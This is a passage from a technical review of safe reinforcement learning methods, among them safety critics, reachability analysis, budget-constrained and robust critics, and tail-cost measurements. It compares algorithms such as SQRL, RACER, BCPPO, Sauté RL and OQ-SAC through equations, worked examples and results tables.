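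In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) argue that aleatoric uncertainty dominates once the policy has settled, but epistemic uncertainty contributes more to catastrophic failures during training. They note that WCSAC's Gaussian critic represents only aleatoric uncertainty.

### SQRL: failing in practice first

Most of the early work on this problem, from 2020, used a simpler critic. It predicts the probability of a single failure that ends the episode, such as a fall, instead of a distribution of cost.

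Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train such a critic in a setting where failures do little harm and then use it to protect the agent in a harder task. They call the method safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning (SQRL). With I(s) = 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere, the critic's Bellman equation is:

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + (1-I(s))\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\right]$$

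The factor 1 − I(s) stops the sum at the first failure, so the value stays between 0 and 1. This value is a heavily discounted probability of failure. At the default $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ of 0.7, a fall that is certain to happen seven steps ahead has a value of about 0.08.

*Action masking* applies the critic. The agent gives zero probability to every action whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold ε and rescales the rest:

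$$\bar\pi(a|s) \propto \begin{cases} \pi(a|s) & \text{if } Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) \le \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent samples several actions, discards those with a predicted risk above a threshold, and picks among the rest. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk. The default threshold is 0.1, so the agent would not discard an action that leads to the fall seven steps ahead. It would only react one step later, when the fall is six steps away.

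The choice of a′ in the Bellman equation matters, because an action's risk depends on what the agent does next. Suppose a robot can take a careful step along a ledge, after which a random policy would fall 30% of the time. A critic trained on that policy's behaviour gives the careful step a risk of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the mask blocks it. But the masked policy would never choose the fatal second step, so the true risk is close to zero. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic under the policy it constrains.

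Their implementation departs from this by drawing a′ in the Bellman target from the unmasked policy, even though the robot collects its data with the masked one. Srinivasan and colleagues explain that the critic is too pessimistic early in training and would reject most safe actions. But by their own argument, sampling from the unmasked policy should also make the critic pessimistic, so the change replaces one source of excess caution with another.

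After pre-training, the agent learns the new task with masked actions and a Lagrangian penalty on predicted risk. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the agent's discounted failure probability stays below ε throughout this learning. The proof assumes that the critic is exact and that the pre-training data cover every state and action the agent will meet, which together remove the problem of epistemic uncertainty. It also assumes that a safe action always exists and that any step that can lead directly to failure does so with a probability above ε.

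All the experiments were in simulation. A Minitaur that had practised at 0.3 metres per second learned to run at 0.4 while falling in about 5% of episodes, roughly a third of the rate for ordinary SAC. In a task where a five-fingered hand turns a cube, SQRL dropped the cube least often, but SAC turned it better. In a navigation task, the threshold ε controlled how much risk the agent took. At ε = 0.2 the agent crossed a narrow bridge between two lava pits, and at 0.05 it took the longer route around them.

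### Overestimating risk on purpose

Bharadhwaj and colleagues make the critic err on the side of caution. Their method, Conservative Safety Critics (CSC), adds a term to the critic's loss that raises the predicted risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the buffer. For one state, with b for the buffer's action frequencies, y for the Bellman target and ω for the weight of the new term, the loss is:

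$$\omega\left(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim b}[Q_C] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim \pi}[Q_C]\right) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim b}\left[(Q_C - y)^2\right]$$

If the critic can fit each action separately, setting the derivative to zero gives:

$$Q_C(s,a) = y + \omega\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{b(a|s)} - 1\right)$$

The formula adds a large amount to the estimated risk of an action that the policy favours but has rarely tried. At ω = 0.05, for example, it adds 0.15 if the action has probability 0.4 under the policy and 0.1 in the buffer. If the two probabilities are swapped, it subtracts about 0.04. The critic is therefore conservative on average over the policy's choices, but it can underestimate the risk of an individual action.

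During data collection, the agent resamples its action up to 100 times to find one below the threshold. The threshold tightens as failures become more common:

$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)\,(\chi - \hat{V}_C)$$

Here χ is the permitted failure probability and $\hat{V}_C$ is the average number of failures per episode in the last round. If that average exceeds χ, the threshold is negative. No probability can be negative, so no action meets the threshold, and the agent takes the sampled action with the lowest predicted risk.

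CSC updates the policy in small trust-region steps. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove an upper bound on the failure probability after each step, with the same kind of error term that made Canary's bound loose. The critic's deliberate overestimate offsets this term, but the overestimate has to be large. At γ = 0.99 and a trust region of 0.01, it must be about 14 times the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. If that advantage is 0.01, the critic must overestimate by 0.14 on average, which is large compared with the failure probability of 0.03 permitted in the experiments.

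On simulated navigation, robot-arm and walking tasks, CSC cut failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, while earning similar or better rewards. CPO and a method with an ensemble of critics also brought failures close to zero, but much later than CSC. Even with χ set to zero, CSC had quite a few failures at the start, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute mainly to errors in the untrained critic. The average failure rate dropped below the specified limit after about 500 episodes.

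### Recovery RL: a second policy takes over

SQRL and CSC use one policy for both the task and safety, while *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses two. The task policy maximises reward and ignores safety. The recovery policy aims only to lower the predicted failure probability, and it takes over whenever the task policy proposes an action above the risk threshold.

Overriding the task policy's actions can interfere with its learning. Suppose the task policy proposes driving forwards, but the recovery policy brakes instead and the robot stops. If the replay buffer records "brake", the task policy never learns that its own proposal led to a stop, and it may keep proposing to drive forwards. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore record the proposed action instead of the executed one. Without this relabelling, their robot rarely completed its task.

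The critic and recovery policy are pre-trained on supervised examples of failure. In a task where a simulated arm pulls one block from a group without toppling the others, the data consisted of 20,000 steps, 363 of them with violations. Removing this pre-training hurt performance far more than switching off later updates did. Much of the safety therefore came from accidents that people had arranged beforehand. Only about 1,000 steps of such data were needed for good performance.

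Thananjeyan and colleagues also tested Recovery RL on a da Vinci surgical robot. Using images from above, the robot had to guide its tip to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles. The researchers gave it 6,000 practice steps, including 649 with violations. Over three runs, Recovery RL had about three times as many successes per violation as the next best method. In simulation, the advantage ranged from 2 to 20 times.

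The ratio exaggerates differences when violations are rare. It is the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of violations plus one, so 100 successes give a ratio of about 50 with one violation and 25 with three. Even when counted separately, Recovery RL had more successes and fewer violations on the surgical robot than either comparison method.

The remaining violations show whether the critic or the recovery policy was at fault. In the block task, the recovery policy was already in control in at least 95% of violations, so the critic had detected the danger, though perhaps too late. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was in control in none of the violations, so the critic had missed the danger every time.

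### Using disagreement between critics

An *ensemble* is a group of critics with different random starting weights. The critics learn similar predictions where data are plentiful, but their predictions can differ where data are missing, so their disagreement is a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty. ORAC subtracts this disagreement from predicted cost to encourage exploration. An algorithm can add it instead to make training safer.

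Stachowicz and Levine's method, RACER, uses an ensemble of distributional critics, so it accounts for both kinds of uncertainty. It pools the critics' predicted distributions and takes the CVaR of the mixture. Suppose four of five critics predict no cost on the unfamiliar ramp, and the fifth predicts a 50% chance of a cost of 100. The mixture then has a 10% chance of a cost of 100, so its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100. Averaging the five separate CVaRs would give only 20. Stachowicz and Levine prove that the pooled estimate is never less cautious than the average. In one simulated rollover, only one member of the ensemble predicted the danger, but its prediction changed the CVaR sharply.

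RACER also trains the critics to predict a wider spread of returns for actions beyond its current limits. It starts with a low speed limit and raises it only as long as a higher speed improves the predicted lower tail of returns. RACER has no separate cost or budget. Instead, a failure ends the episode with no further reward, and the agent maximises the CVaR of its return.

The main tests used a simulated off-road car, with 250,000 training steps and five runs per method. Each cell gives the number of rollovers during training and the final speed in metres per second.

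| Method | Flat ground | Bumpy ground |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 / 5.87 | 363 / 4.23 |
| SAC with action masking | 245 / 5.91 | 265 / 3.99 |
| WCSAC (Gaussian critic) | 253 / 2.33 | 445 / 3.85 |
| RACER | 69 / 6.81 | 100 / 4.59 |
| RACER, no epistemic uncertainty | 122 / 6.10 | 165 / 4.60 |
| RACER, no adaptive speed limit | 108 / 6.92 | 152 / 4.67 |

RACER had about a quarter as many rollovers as SAC. Without its treatment of epistemic uncertainty, it had 77% more rollovers than the full version on flat ground and 65% more on bumpy ground, but still fewer than half as many as SAC. The tail objective and the speed limit therefore account for most of the improvement. Action masking helped RACER only modestly because its critic, unlike SQRL's, had no earlier failures to learn from.

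On a real one-tenth-scale car, RACER crashed twice during training and SAC crashed four times. RACER had no crashes above 2 metres per second, while SAC had two. RACER also reached a higher final speed. These crash counts are too small to show much by themselves.

Uncertainty-Aware Safety Propagation Critics (USPC), a 2026 method by Demiray, Ceyani and Oguz, makes a cautious cost estimate by adding the spread of an ensemble of critics' predictions to their mean. It then treats actions close to a safe one as safe too. This account comes from *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026), which describes the critics as scalar. If each critic predicts a single number, the spread reflects epistemic uncertainty but not the randomness of outcomes.

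### BCPPO: a penalty for disagreement

Hou and colleagues add critic disagreement to PPO. They train five critics to predict mean future cost, and each critic ignores a random fifth of the samples in every update. Write $\mu_c$ for the mean of the five predictions and $\sigma_c$ for their standard deviation. The penalty comes from a formula that Louis Bachelier published in 1900 for pricing financial options, which gives the expected amount by which a Gaussian quantity exceeds a level K:

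$$\mathbb{E}[\max(X-K,0)] = (\mu_c-K)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma_c\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_c-K}{\sigma_c}$$

BCPPO sets K at $\mu_c + 1.795\,\sigma_c$ by default, so the mean cancels and the option formula reduces to $0.0145\,\sigma_c$. With the default weight of 0.15, the penalty is about $0.0022\,\sigma_c$. The option formula only supplies a constant, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that penalising the standard deviation directly with the same constant would be identical.

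The policy update combines the penalty with the reward and cost advantages, $A_r$ and $A_c$:

$$A = \mathrm{norm}(A_r) - \lambda\,\mathrm{norm}(A_c + 0.0022\,\sigma_c)$$

Here "norm" rescales each part to have mean 0 and variance 1 within the batch. A PID controller still sets λ from the average cost alone. When the average cost is low enough for λ to be zero, the penalty is zero too, however much the critics' estimates differ. On the Ant task, λ was positive in only 0.1% of the logged updates, so the penalty can hardly explain the results there.

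Hou and colleagues compared seven methods on five tasks, with five training runs each, for a total of 175 runs. They replaced the tasks' usual costs with one of their own:

$$c(s,a) = c_a\,\lVert a\rVert^2 + c_b\,\mathbb{1}\{\lVert o(s)\rVert > 15\}$$

The first term penalizes forceful actions. The second adds a spike whenever the vector of sensor readings, o(s), has a length above 15. The spike produces rare high costs but doesn't correspond to hitting a hazard, and Hou and colleagues call it a stress test rather than a physical model.

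In the selection below, each cell gives the final policy's return and the CVaR of its cost per step at α = 0.05.

| Method | Goal1 | Push1 | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCPPO | 17.4 / 0.173 | 0.72 / 0.198 | 773 / 0.013 |
| PPO with sampled CVaR | 17.1 / 0.053 | 0.19 / 0.284 | 607 / 0.009 |
| PPO with quantile critic | 10.0 / 0.349 | 0.32 / 0.282 | 533 / 0.011 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 18.8 / 2.013 | 0.41 / 1.332 | 3,498 / 0.099 |
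| CPO | 25.1 / 1.695 | 0.31 / 1.464 | 2,341 / 0.015 |
| WCSAC (Gaussian critic) | −0.01 / 0.006 | −2.25 / 1.078 | 3,129 / 0.016 |

No other method had both a higher average return and a lower average CVaR than BCPPO on any of the five tasks. On Push1, BCPPO was better than all six others on both measures. But not being beaten on both measures at once is a weak criterion. WCSAC also meets it on Goal1, with a return of about zero, because its CVaR was the lowest. PPO with sampled CVaR had nearly the same return as BCPPO on that task, with less than a third of the CVaR. On Hopper, WCSAC had four times BCPPO's return with a slightly higher CVaR.

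The CVaR figures are also noisy. Each policy ran for 20 test episodes, so its worst 5% is a single episode. The confidence intervals favoured BCPPO on both measures in only three of the 30 comparisons with other methods. These results describe final policies, so they don't show whether BCPPO had fewer accidents while learning.

In a separate experiment, Hou and colleagues tested whether disagreement detects missing data by removing one region of the training data and retraining the critics. Disagreement identified the missing region better than when the same amount of data was removed in a less structured way, by 0.10 to 0.17 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers state that the penalty is not a tail probability or a bound on the critic's error, and that it provides no safety guarantee.

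### When the critic is wrong

A critic's mistake can last indefinitely if it blocks a safe action, as happened when WCSAC overestimated the risk of the long route in GuardedMaze. When a critic allows an unsafe action, an accident provides the data that corrects the critic.

Masking also tends to select underestimates. Suppose every available action has a true failure probability of 0.2, and the critic's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest of 100 predictions will typically be about 0.075, which passes a threshold of 0.1. Resampling more often makes the agent more likely to find an unsafe action that the critic rates as safe. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, also warns that an imperfect critic weakens CSC's guarantee.

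Making every estimate more cautious reduces these errors but blocks more safe actions. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) instead varies the caution with the critic's uncertainty. It reports about 40% fewer violations, with rewards that match or exceed those of other methods. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a learned model of the environment. Its filter requires the model's predictions to be sufficiently certain, and it made exploration substantially safer than earlier neural-network filters did.

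Such methods depend on an accurate uncertainty estimate. Critics that learn from the same data can make the same mistake, and the penalty for disagreement is then close to zero because they agree. Stachowicz and Levine present RACER only as a way to reduce failures, not as a safety constraint for this kind of use. They expect that eliminating failures would require additional knowledge of the task.

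## Can a critic enforce a limit that must never be broken?

A critic can represent a limit that must never be broken, but the limit is guaranteed to hold only if the critic's predictions are exact and some policy can meet the limit. Exact predictions are hard to get from a neural network, and noise in the environment makes it hard for any policy to stay within the limit every time.

Methods for enforcing a limit that must never be broken define the worst case differently. Reachability critics predict the worst moment on the path ahead. Budget-tracking methods require the total cost of every episode to stay within the budget. Robust critics assume the most harmful sensor error, outside force or modelling error within a fixed range.

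### The worst moment on a path

An ordinary safety critic adds up future costs. A *reachability* critic keeps only the largest violation, an idea from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis in control engineering. Write h(s) for the violation in state s, which is positive inside a hazard zone and negative outside it. If every action has a single certain outcome, the worst violation still to come under a policy satisfies:

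$$V_h(s) = \max\{h(s),\; V_h(s')\}$$

If $V_h(s)$ is zero or less, the robot never enters an unsafe zone. The *feasible set* contains every state from which some policy can achieve this. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a state can be safe now and still lie outside this set, as when a car is moving too fast and is too close to an obstacle to brake in time.

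This equation is awkward to learn from because it can have many solutions. Suppose a robot is parked 3 metres outside a zone, so h = −3 and the next state is the same as the current one. The equation becomes V = max{−3, V}, which holds for any V of −3 or more. If the critic's initial estimate is 5, training on this equation will never correct it.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem with a discounted version:

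$$V_h(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\{h(s),\; V_h(s')\}$$

Each update now multiplies the largest error by at most γ. At γ = 0.9, the parked robot's value falls from 5 to 4.2, then 3.48, and approaches −3. Classical solvers are practical only for small problems, but Fisac and colleagues learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. They checked their results against known solutions where these existed.

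Now suppose a robot is moving too fast to stop. It passes from 3 metres outside a zone to 1 metre outside, then gets stuck 1 metre inside. With γ = 0.9 and a cost of 1 for each step in the zone, the critics should learn these values:

| State | h | Discounted sum of costs | Worst violation | Worst violation, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m outside | −3 | 8.1 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 1 m outside | −1 | 9 | 1 | 0.80 |
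| 1 m inside, stuck | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The discounted values are positive in all three states, which correctly indicates that the robot is bound to enter the zone. But if the path started one state earlier, 5 metres outside the zone, the value there would be 0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × 0.42, or about −0.12. The critic would rate that state as safe although the robot cannot avoid the zone. At γ = 0.99 the value is 0.88, which is correctly positive. According to *λ-Reachability* (2026), the discounted solution approaches the original one as γ approaches 1. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a different discounted equation that keeps the original boundary between safe and unsafe states.

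A reachability critic also does not measure how long a violation lasts. If the robot left the zone after one step, its worst violation would still be 1. The critic therefore suits collisions, but not harm that builds up over time.

### Earning reward inside the feasible set

A robot that always minimises its worst violation is safe but may never do its job. Yu and colleagues therefore maximise return subject to $V_h(s) \le 0$ in every feasible starting state. From infeasible states, the policy only tries to make the violation as small as possible. Their method, RCRL, minimises this loss over starting states:

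$$\mathbb{E}\left[-V^r(s) + \lambda(s)\,V_h(s)\right]$$

Here $V^r$ is the expected return, and the Lagrange multiplier λ(s) can differ from state to state. A dangerous state therefore gets a high penalty regardless of what happens in other states, whereas WCSAC applies a single safety weight to all states.

In an infeasible state, no policy can meet the limit, so λ(s) grows without bound. Yu and colleagues cap it at a large value. They prove that the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy that is safe throughout the largest feasible set, provided the starting states cover that set. The proof assumes deterministic dynamics. In tests that included Safety Gym, RCRL satisfied its constraints and achieved competitive returns.

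### What noise does to a strict limit

Suppose the robot brakes 1 metre outside a zone. Nine times in ten it stops there, and one time in ten it slides 1 metre inside. Its worst violation is −1 if it stays outside and 1 if it slides in. A network trained on squared errors learns the average, −0.8, and rates the state as safe because that value is negative.

Using the worst possible outcome instead of the average gives the correct answer here, but it can rule out every policy. If the length of a slide follows a Gaussian distribution, a slide of any length is possible, so no state near a zone is completely safe, and over a long episode there may be no safe policy. Soft actor-critic's random policy adds to the problem. The designer can switch off the policy's randomness after training, but not the noise in the world.

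RESPO, the method in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), learns p, the discounted probability of entering an unsafe state, instead of a worst violation. The equation for p is another form of the one for SQRL's critic. Averaging over outcomes makes sense for a probability, and in the braking example it gives 0.1γ, the discounted chance of entering the zone. RESPO uses p to balance two aims, maximising return with an expected cost of zero in feasible states and minimising cost in infeasible ones. But if every policy carries some risk, no state allows an expected cost of exactly zero, so the agent can only reduce cost.

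A designer can instead state how much risk is acceptable. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, require the agent to reach a target without entering an unsafe state, with probability at least p, at the lowest possible cost. Their critic satisfies:

$$V(s) = \max\left\{h(s),\; \min\{g(s),\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\}\right\}$$

In this equation, h is a positive number M in unsafe states and −M elsewhere. g is −M at the target and positive elsewhere. The value V is therefore −M at the target and M in an unsafe state. Pan and colleagues prove that the probability of success is at least −V/M whenever V is negative.

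Discounting puts this bound far below the true probability of success on long tasks. If a robot is certain to reach its target in 200 steps, then at γ = 0.99 the bound is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. Pan and colleagues correct for this by dividing the bound by the average of γ^T over successful runs, where T is the number of steps to the target. In this example the corrected figure is 1, which is the true probability. But a second network has to estimate the average, and if its estimate is half the true value, the estimated probability of success doubles. Pan and colleagues state that the corrected figure is not a certified bound.

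In the experiments with p = 0.5 and noise in the robot's actions, Hopper reached its target safely in 94% of runs and HalfCheetah in 80%. For Hopper, raising p to between 0.8 and 1 increased the cost sharply and hardly improved the success rate. With that much noise, a stricter requirement mostly made the robot work harder to avoid failures it couldn't prevent.

*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) measures safety by how fast the chance of survival falls over time. If a policy leaves the safe states with probability 0.01 at each step, its chance of lasting 1,000 steps is about 1 in 23,000. An emergency controller minimises this rate of decline, assuming that the regular controller picks the most dangerous action. The regular controller minimises average cost using transition probabilities conditional on survival, so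 it plans as though accidents won't happen, even when survival isn't certain.

Lin and colleagues prove that their policy never leaves the safe states if some emergency policy can block every unsafe transition, whatever the regular controller does. The guarantee applies only to the exact policy that learning converges to, run without exploration, so it does not cover training or a policy trained for a finite time. Both test problems, with 23 and 170 states, include a "Shield" action that blocks unsafe moves. The final policies had no violations, while RCRL and RESPO often failed with the same actions available. The method therefore learned to use a perfect shield, which a real robot may not have.

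### A total that must stay within budget

A limit on the worst moment can't express a budget of 25 unsafe steps per episode. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) enforces such a budget by adding the remaining budget, z, to the state. It starts at d and falls with every cost, as the remaining threshold w does in the CVaR methods. Without discounting, this limits the plain sum of costs over the episode. The agent receives its usual reward while z is zero or more, but a penalty of −n replaces that reward at every step once z is negative.

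The earlier two-step problem has a budget of 1.95. The first move leaves 0.95, and a second would leave −0.05 and trigger the penalty. If n is large enough, the agent moves exactly once, which is the best policy under an almost-sure limit.

Sauté changes only the environment, so it works with PPO, TRPO, SAC and model-based algorithms. It has no Lagrange multiplier to tune. If training episodes start with different budgets, a single policy can learn to handle all of them. The remaining budget is exact because the program calculates it from observed costs, but the critic still has to predict which actions will use it up.

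The guarantee depends on the size of the penalty, n. Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal values approach those of the strict problem as n grows, but any finite n leaves room for rare violations. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 extra unit of reward and has a 0.001 chance of exhausting the budget, after which the penalties total 100. The expected penalty is only 0.1, so the agent takes the shortcut. A total above 1,000 would stop it, but if the chance were 0.0001, even a total of 2,000 would be too small. With an infinite penalty, every policy that might overspend is infinitely bad. If noise means that every policy might overspend, the agent has no reason to prefer one to another.

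Pan and colleagues found Sauté far too cautious on tasks where every step has a cost, and it often failed to reach the target. This was partly because they set Sauté's budget to the average cost of their own method, so Sauté had to keep every episode within a limit that their method met only on average.

Yu and colleagues note that a reachability critic can also enforce a budget if h is defined as −z. The worst violation is then the largest overspend, so the agent can learn that overspending by 1 is better than overspending by 100. Sauté's penalty doesn't make that distinction.

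### The worst disturbance

CVaR already gives some protection against wrong probabilities. Robust methods go further and choose the most harmful disturbance at each step.

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, combine this idea with reachability. During training, an adversary observes the agent's action and then picks a disturbance. One critic learns the smallest safety margin that the policy will have, where a negative margin is a violation. A second critic learns the task return, but its value for an action can't exceed the margin multiplied by a large constant K. For γ close to 1, this is approximately:

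$$Q(s,a) \approx \min\left\{r + \mathbb{E}[V(s')],\; K \cdot \text{margin}(s,a)\right\}$$

Suppose crossing a zone has a task value of 60 and a margin of −0.1 metres, while a detour has a task value of 40 and a margin of 0.1 metres. Multiplying the margins by K = 1,100 gives limits of −110 for crossing and 110 for the detour. Each value is capped at its limit, so crossing drops to −110, the detour stays at 40, and the robot takes the detour.

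For problems small enough to store in a table, Rao and colleagues prove that learning converges to the best policy among those that are always safe. The proof assumes that learning ends up close to a safe solution and that K is large enough. If rewards are at most 1 per step, γ is 0.99 and safe policies always keep a margin of at least 0.1, K has to be about 1,010. The required K grows without limit as the margin approaches zero, and large values can make training unstable.

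The neural version, JointSAC, had average episode costs between 0 and 0.03 on eleven tasks with adversarial disturbances. On Hopper, its return was 3,267, compared with 1,170 for a separate safety filter that overrides dangerous actions. However, JointSAC had a few violations on that task and the filter had none. PPO-Lagrangian, with a cost limit of zero, had an average episode cost of 153 on one HalfCheetah task. The reported spread implies that nearly all of this came from one of its five training runs.

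A disturbance can also affect what the robot sees. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, assume that an attacker can alter each observation by up to ε. Write Ω(s′) for all the actions that the policy might take in state s′ as a result. Their critic assumes the costliest of these:

$$Q^c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[c + \gamma \max_{a' \in \Omega(s')} Q^c(s',a')\right]$$

Suppose a robot brakes whenever it measures a distance below 1.1 metres. The true distance is 1 metre and the measurement error is at most 0.2 metres, so the robot might brake or drive on. If the future cost is 0 for braking and 10 for driving on, an ordinary critic uses 0 and TCRL's critic uses 10. The paper's training formula has a minimum where the operator has a maximum, so taken literally, it would train the critic on the least harmful error.

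Xu and colleagues prove that the exact critic gives the highest expected cost that any attack within ε can cause. This is still a limit on the mean cost, even though it assumes the worst attack. The method also depends on finding Ω, which it estimates by computing bounds on the policy network's output.

In tests on four tasks, TCRL had the lowest cost of all methods against an attacker that Xu and colleagues call worst-case. On the Ball-Run task, its cost was 1.6, compared with 242 for a PPO-Lagrangian method without robust training. But this attack was not the worst one possible. TCRL's cost was higher on all four tasks against a simpler attacker that only tried to raise cost, for example 15.6 against 3.8 on Ball-Circle. TCRL also earned more reward under the "worst-case" attack than with no attack, although the attacker was supposed to lower its reward.

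Errors in the model of the environment require another kind of robustness. *DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adapts soft actor-critic to learn from stored data and maximise reward under the worst transition model within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of the estimated one. Suppose the estimated model gives the next state a value of 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. A divergence of 0.1 allows the probability of the bad outcome to rise from 0.1 to about 0.26, which lowers the expected value from 9 to about 7.4. As with CVaR, an outcome with zero probability under the estimated model stays impossible.

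On five tasks, DR-SAC's reward was up to 9.8 times SAC's under common perturbations. DR-SAC has no separate cost or budget, so it protects the robot's performance, but it improves safety only if the reward penalises accidents. A cost critic could use the same construction to find the highest expected cost, but this would still limit only the mean cost.

### From exact critics to neural networks

All these proofs need a critic that is exact, or that learning can bring arbitrarily close to exact. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks break their strict guarantee. Small errors matter more for a reachability critic than for one that predicts total cost. An error of 0.1 hardly matters against a cost budget of 2.5, but in a reachability critic it can change the sign of any value between −0.1 and 0.1, so that an unsafe state is classified as safe. A policy that maximises reward will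 often operate near the boundary between safe and unsafe states, because the fastest safe route tends to pass close to the hazard.

More training doesn't fully solve the problem. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that these critics need many samples and can forget what they have learned, which makes safety hard to guarantee within a limited number of attempts.

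*Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) treats the learned policy's actions as untrusted suggestions and gives a supervisory controller final control over the robot. The safety guarantee comes from this controller, so errors in the network don't make the robot unsafe.

Another option is to check the policy after training. For each test state, He and colleagues compute guaranteed bounds on the actions their navigation policy could take if its observations were slightly wrong. Their CVaR-trained policy, VIA, stayed within the safety margins in 99.1% of states, compared with 97.4% for RCPO. But TD3, which has no safety limit, scored 98.4% and still collided in 15% of trials. The check covers one action at a time, and a series of individually acceptable actions can still end in a collision.

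## Do these methods keep the tail within budget when it is measured?

On speed-limit tasks, several methods have kept the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes within budget while the robot still ran well. On the standard navigation tasks, nobody has yet measured a method doing this while earning a useful return. Most of the evidence comes from Tetteh and Fleming (October 2026), who measured the tail over complete episodes instead of relying on a critic's predictions.

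Each trained policy ran for 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, with a cost budget of 25. The robot always took the policy's mean action instead of sampling one. The average of the ten highest total undiscounted episode costs estimates the CVaR at α = 0.1. All policies for a task faced the same 100 starting conditions, so no policy had easier layouts than another.

### Five standard algorithms on navigation tasks

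The first test covered five algorithms that limit the mean cost. Four appear earlier in this report, and the fifth, FOCOPS, is a first-order method related to CPO.

| Algorithm | Task | Return | Mean cost | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
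| CPO | PointGoal1 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointButton1 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

The worst tenth of episodes had costs of 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Eight of the nine results also exceeded the budget on average, which is the ordinary test of safety. Only CPO on PointGoal1 stayed within budget on average, and its robot hardly did the task, with a return of 2.9.

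Each training run lasted one million steps, which may have been too short. TRPO-Lagrangian's mean cost on PointGoal1 was 47, about twice the 22.9 that Ji and colleagues reported for the same algorithm and task. Most rows average three training runs, but the row for SAC-Lagrangian on PointGoal2 uses only one.

### Stricter limits on the same tasks

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stronger kinds of limit in 38 training runs, 29 on PointGoal1 and 9 on PointButton1:

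- Thirteen runs used a reachability critic, in some cases with a rule like RESPO's that pursues reward only in states the critic considers safe.
- Four runs added the remaining budget to the state, as Sauté RL does.
- Twelve runs kept SAC-Lagrangian's expected-cost critic but set the safety weight λ from the tail of recent training episodes.
- Nine runs used a quantile critic and penalised the predicted CVaR of each action.

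All four failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost grew, return fell towards zero, but the tail stayed far over budget and often got worse. The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes never fell below about 130 on PointGoal1, and was between 200 and 420 on PointButton1. Among the runs that used λ, only those with λ close to zero kept a high return, and their mean cost was far over budget.

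Robots with almost no return still had high costs, which is odd because a robot that stopped outside every hazard zone on PointGoal1 would have an episode cost of zero. A tail-safe policy therefore exists, and the algorithms failed to find it. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go, which would make it hard to penalise danger without also penalising progress. That could explain the lost return, but not the high cost.

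A noisy training signal may be part of the problem. In the third group, λ depended on the last ten training episodes, and the worst tenth of ten episodes is a single episode. If each episode has a 10% chance of going badly, a window of ten contains no bad episode about 35% of the time, and λ then falls. Each setting also had only one training run, so we can't tell which failures would recur with another random seed.

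### Success on speed-limit tasks

For their main experiments, Tetteh and Fleming adapted ORAC into OQ-SAC (optimistic quantile-CVaR SAC). It keeps a form of ORAC's exploratory shift and has three quantile cost critics. The actor's loss penalises the average of the top quarter of the quantiles these critics predict.

The table gives the return and the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes on four locomotion tasks. The last column is the researchers' own version of WCSAC with a Gaussian critic.

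| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 / 0 | 3,255 / 597 | 3,146 / 581 | 2,756 / 0 |
| Hopper | 877 / 1.0 | 1,164 / 97 | 517 / 18 | 1,016 / 180 |
| Ant | 2,656 / 0.9 | 2,909 / 6.1 | 171 / 15 | −683 / 4.5 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 / 10.7 | 1,273 / 6.8 | 551 / 54 | 481 / 34 |

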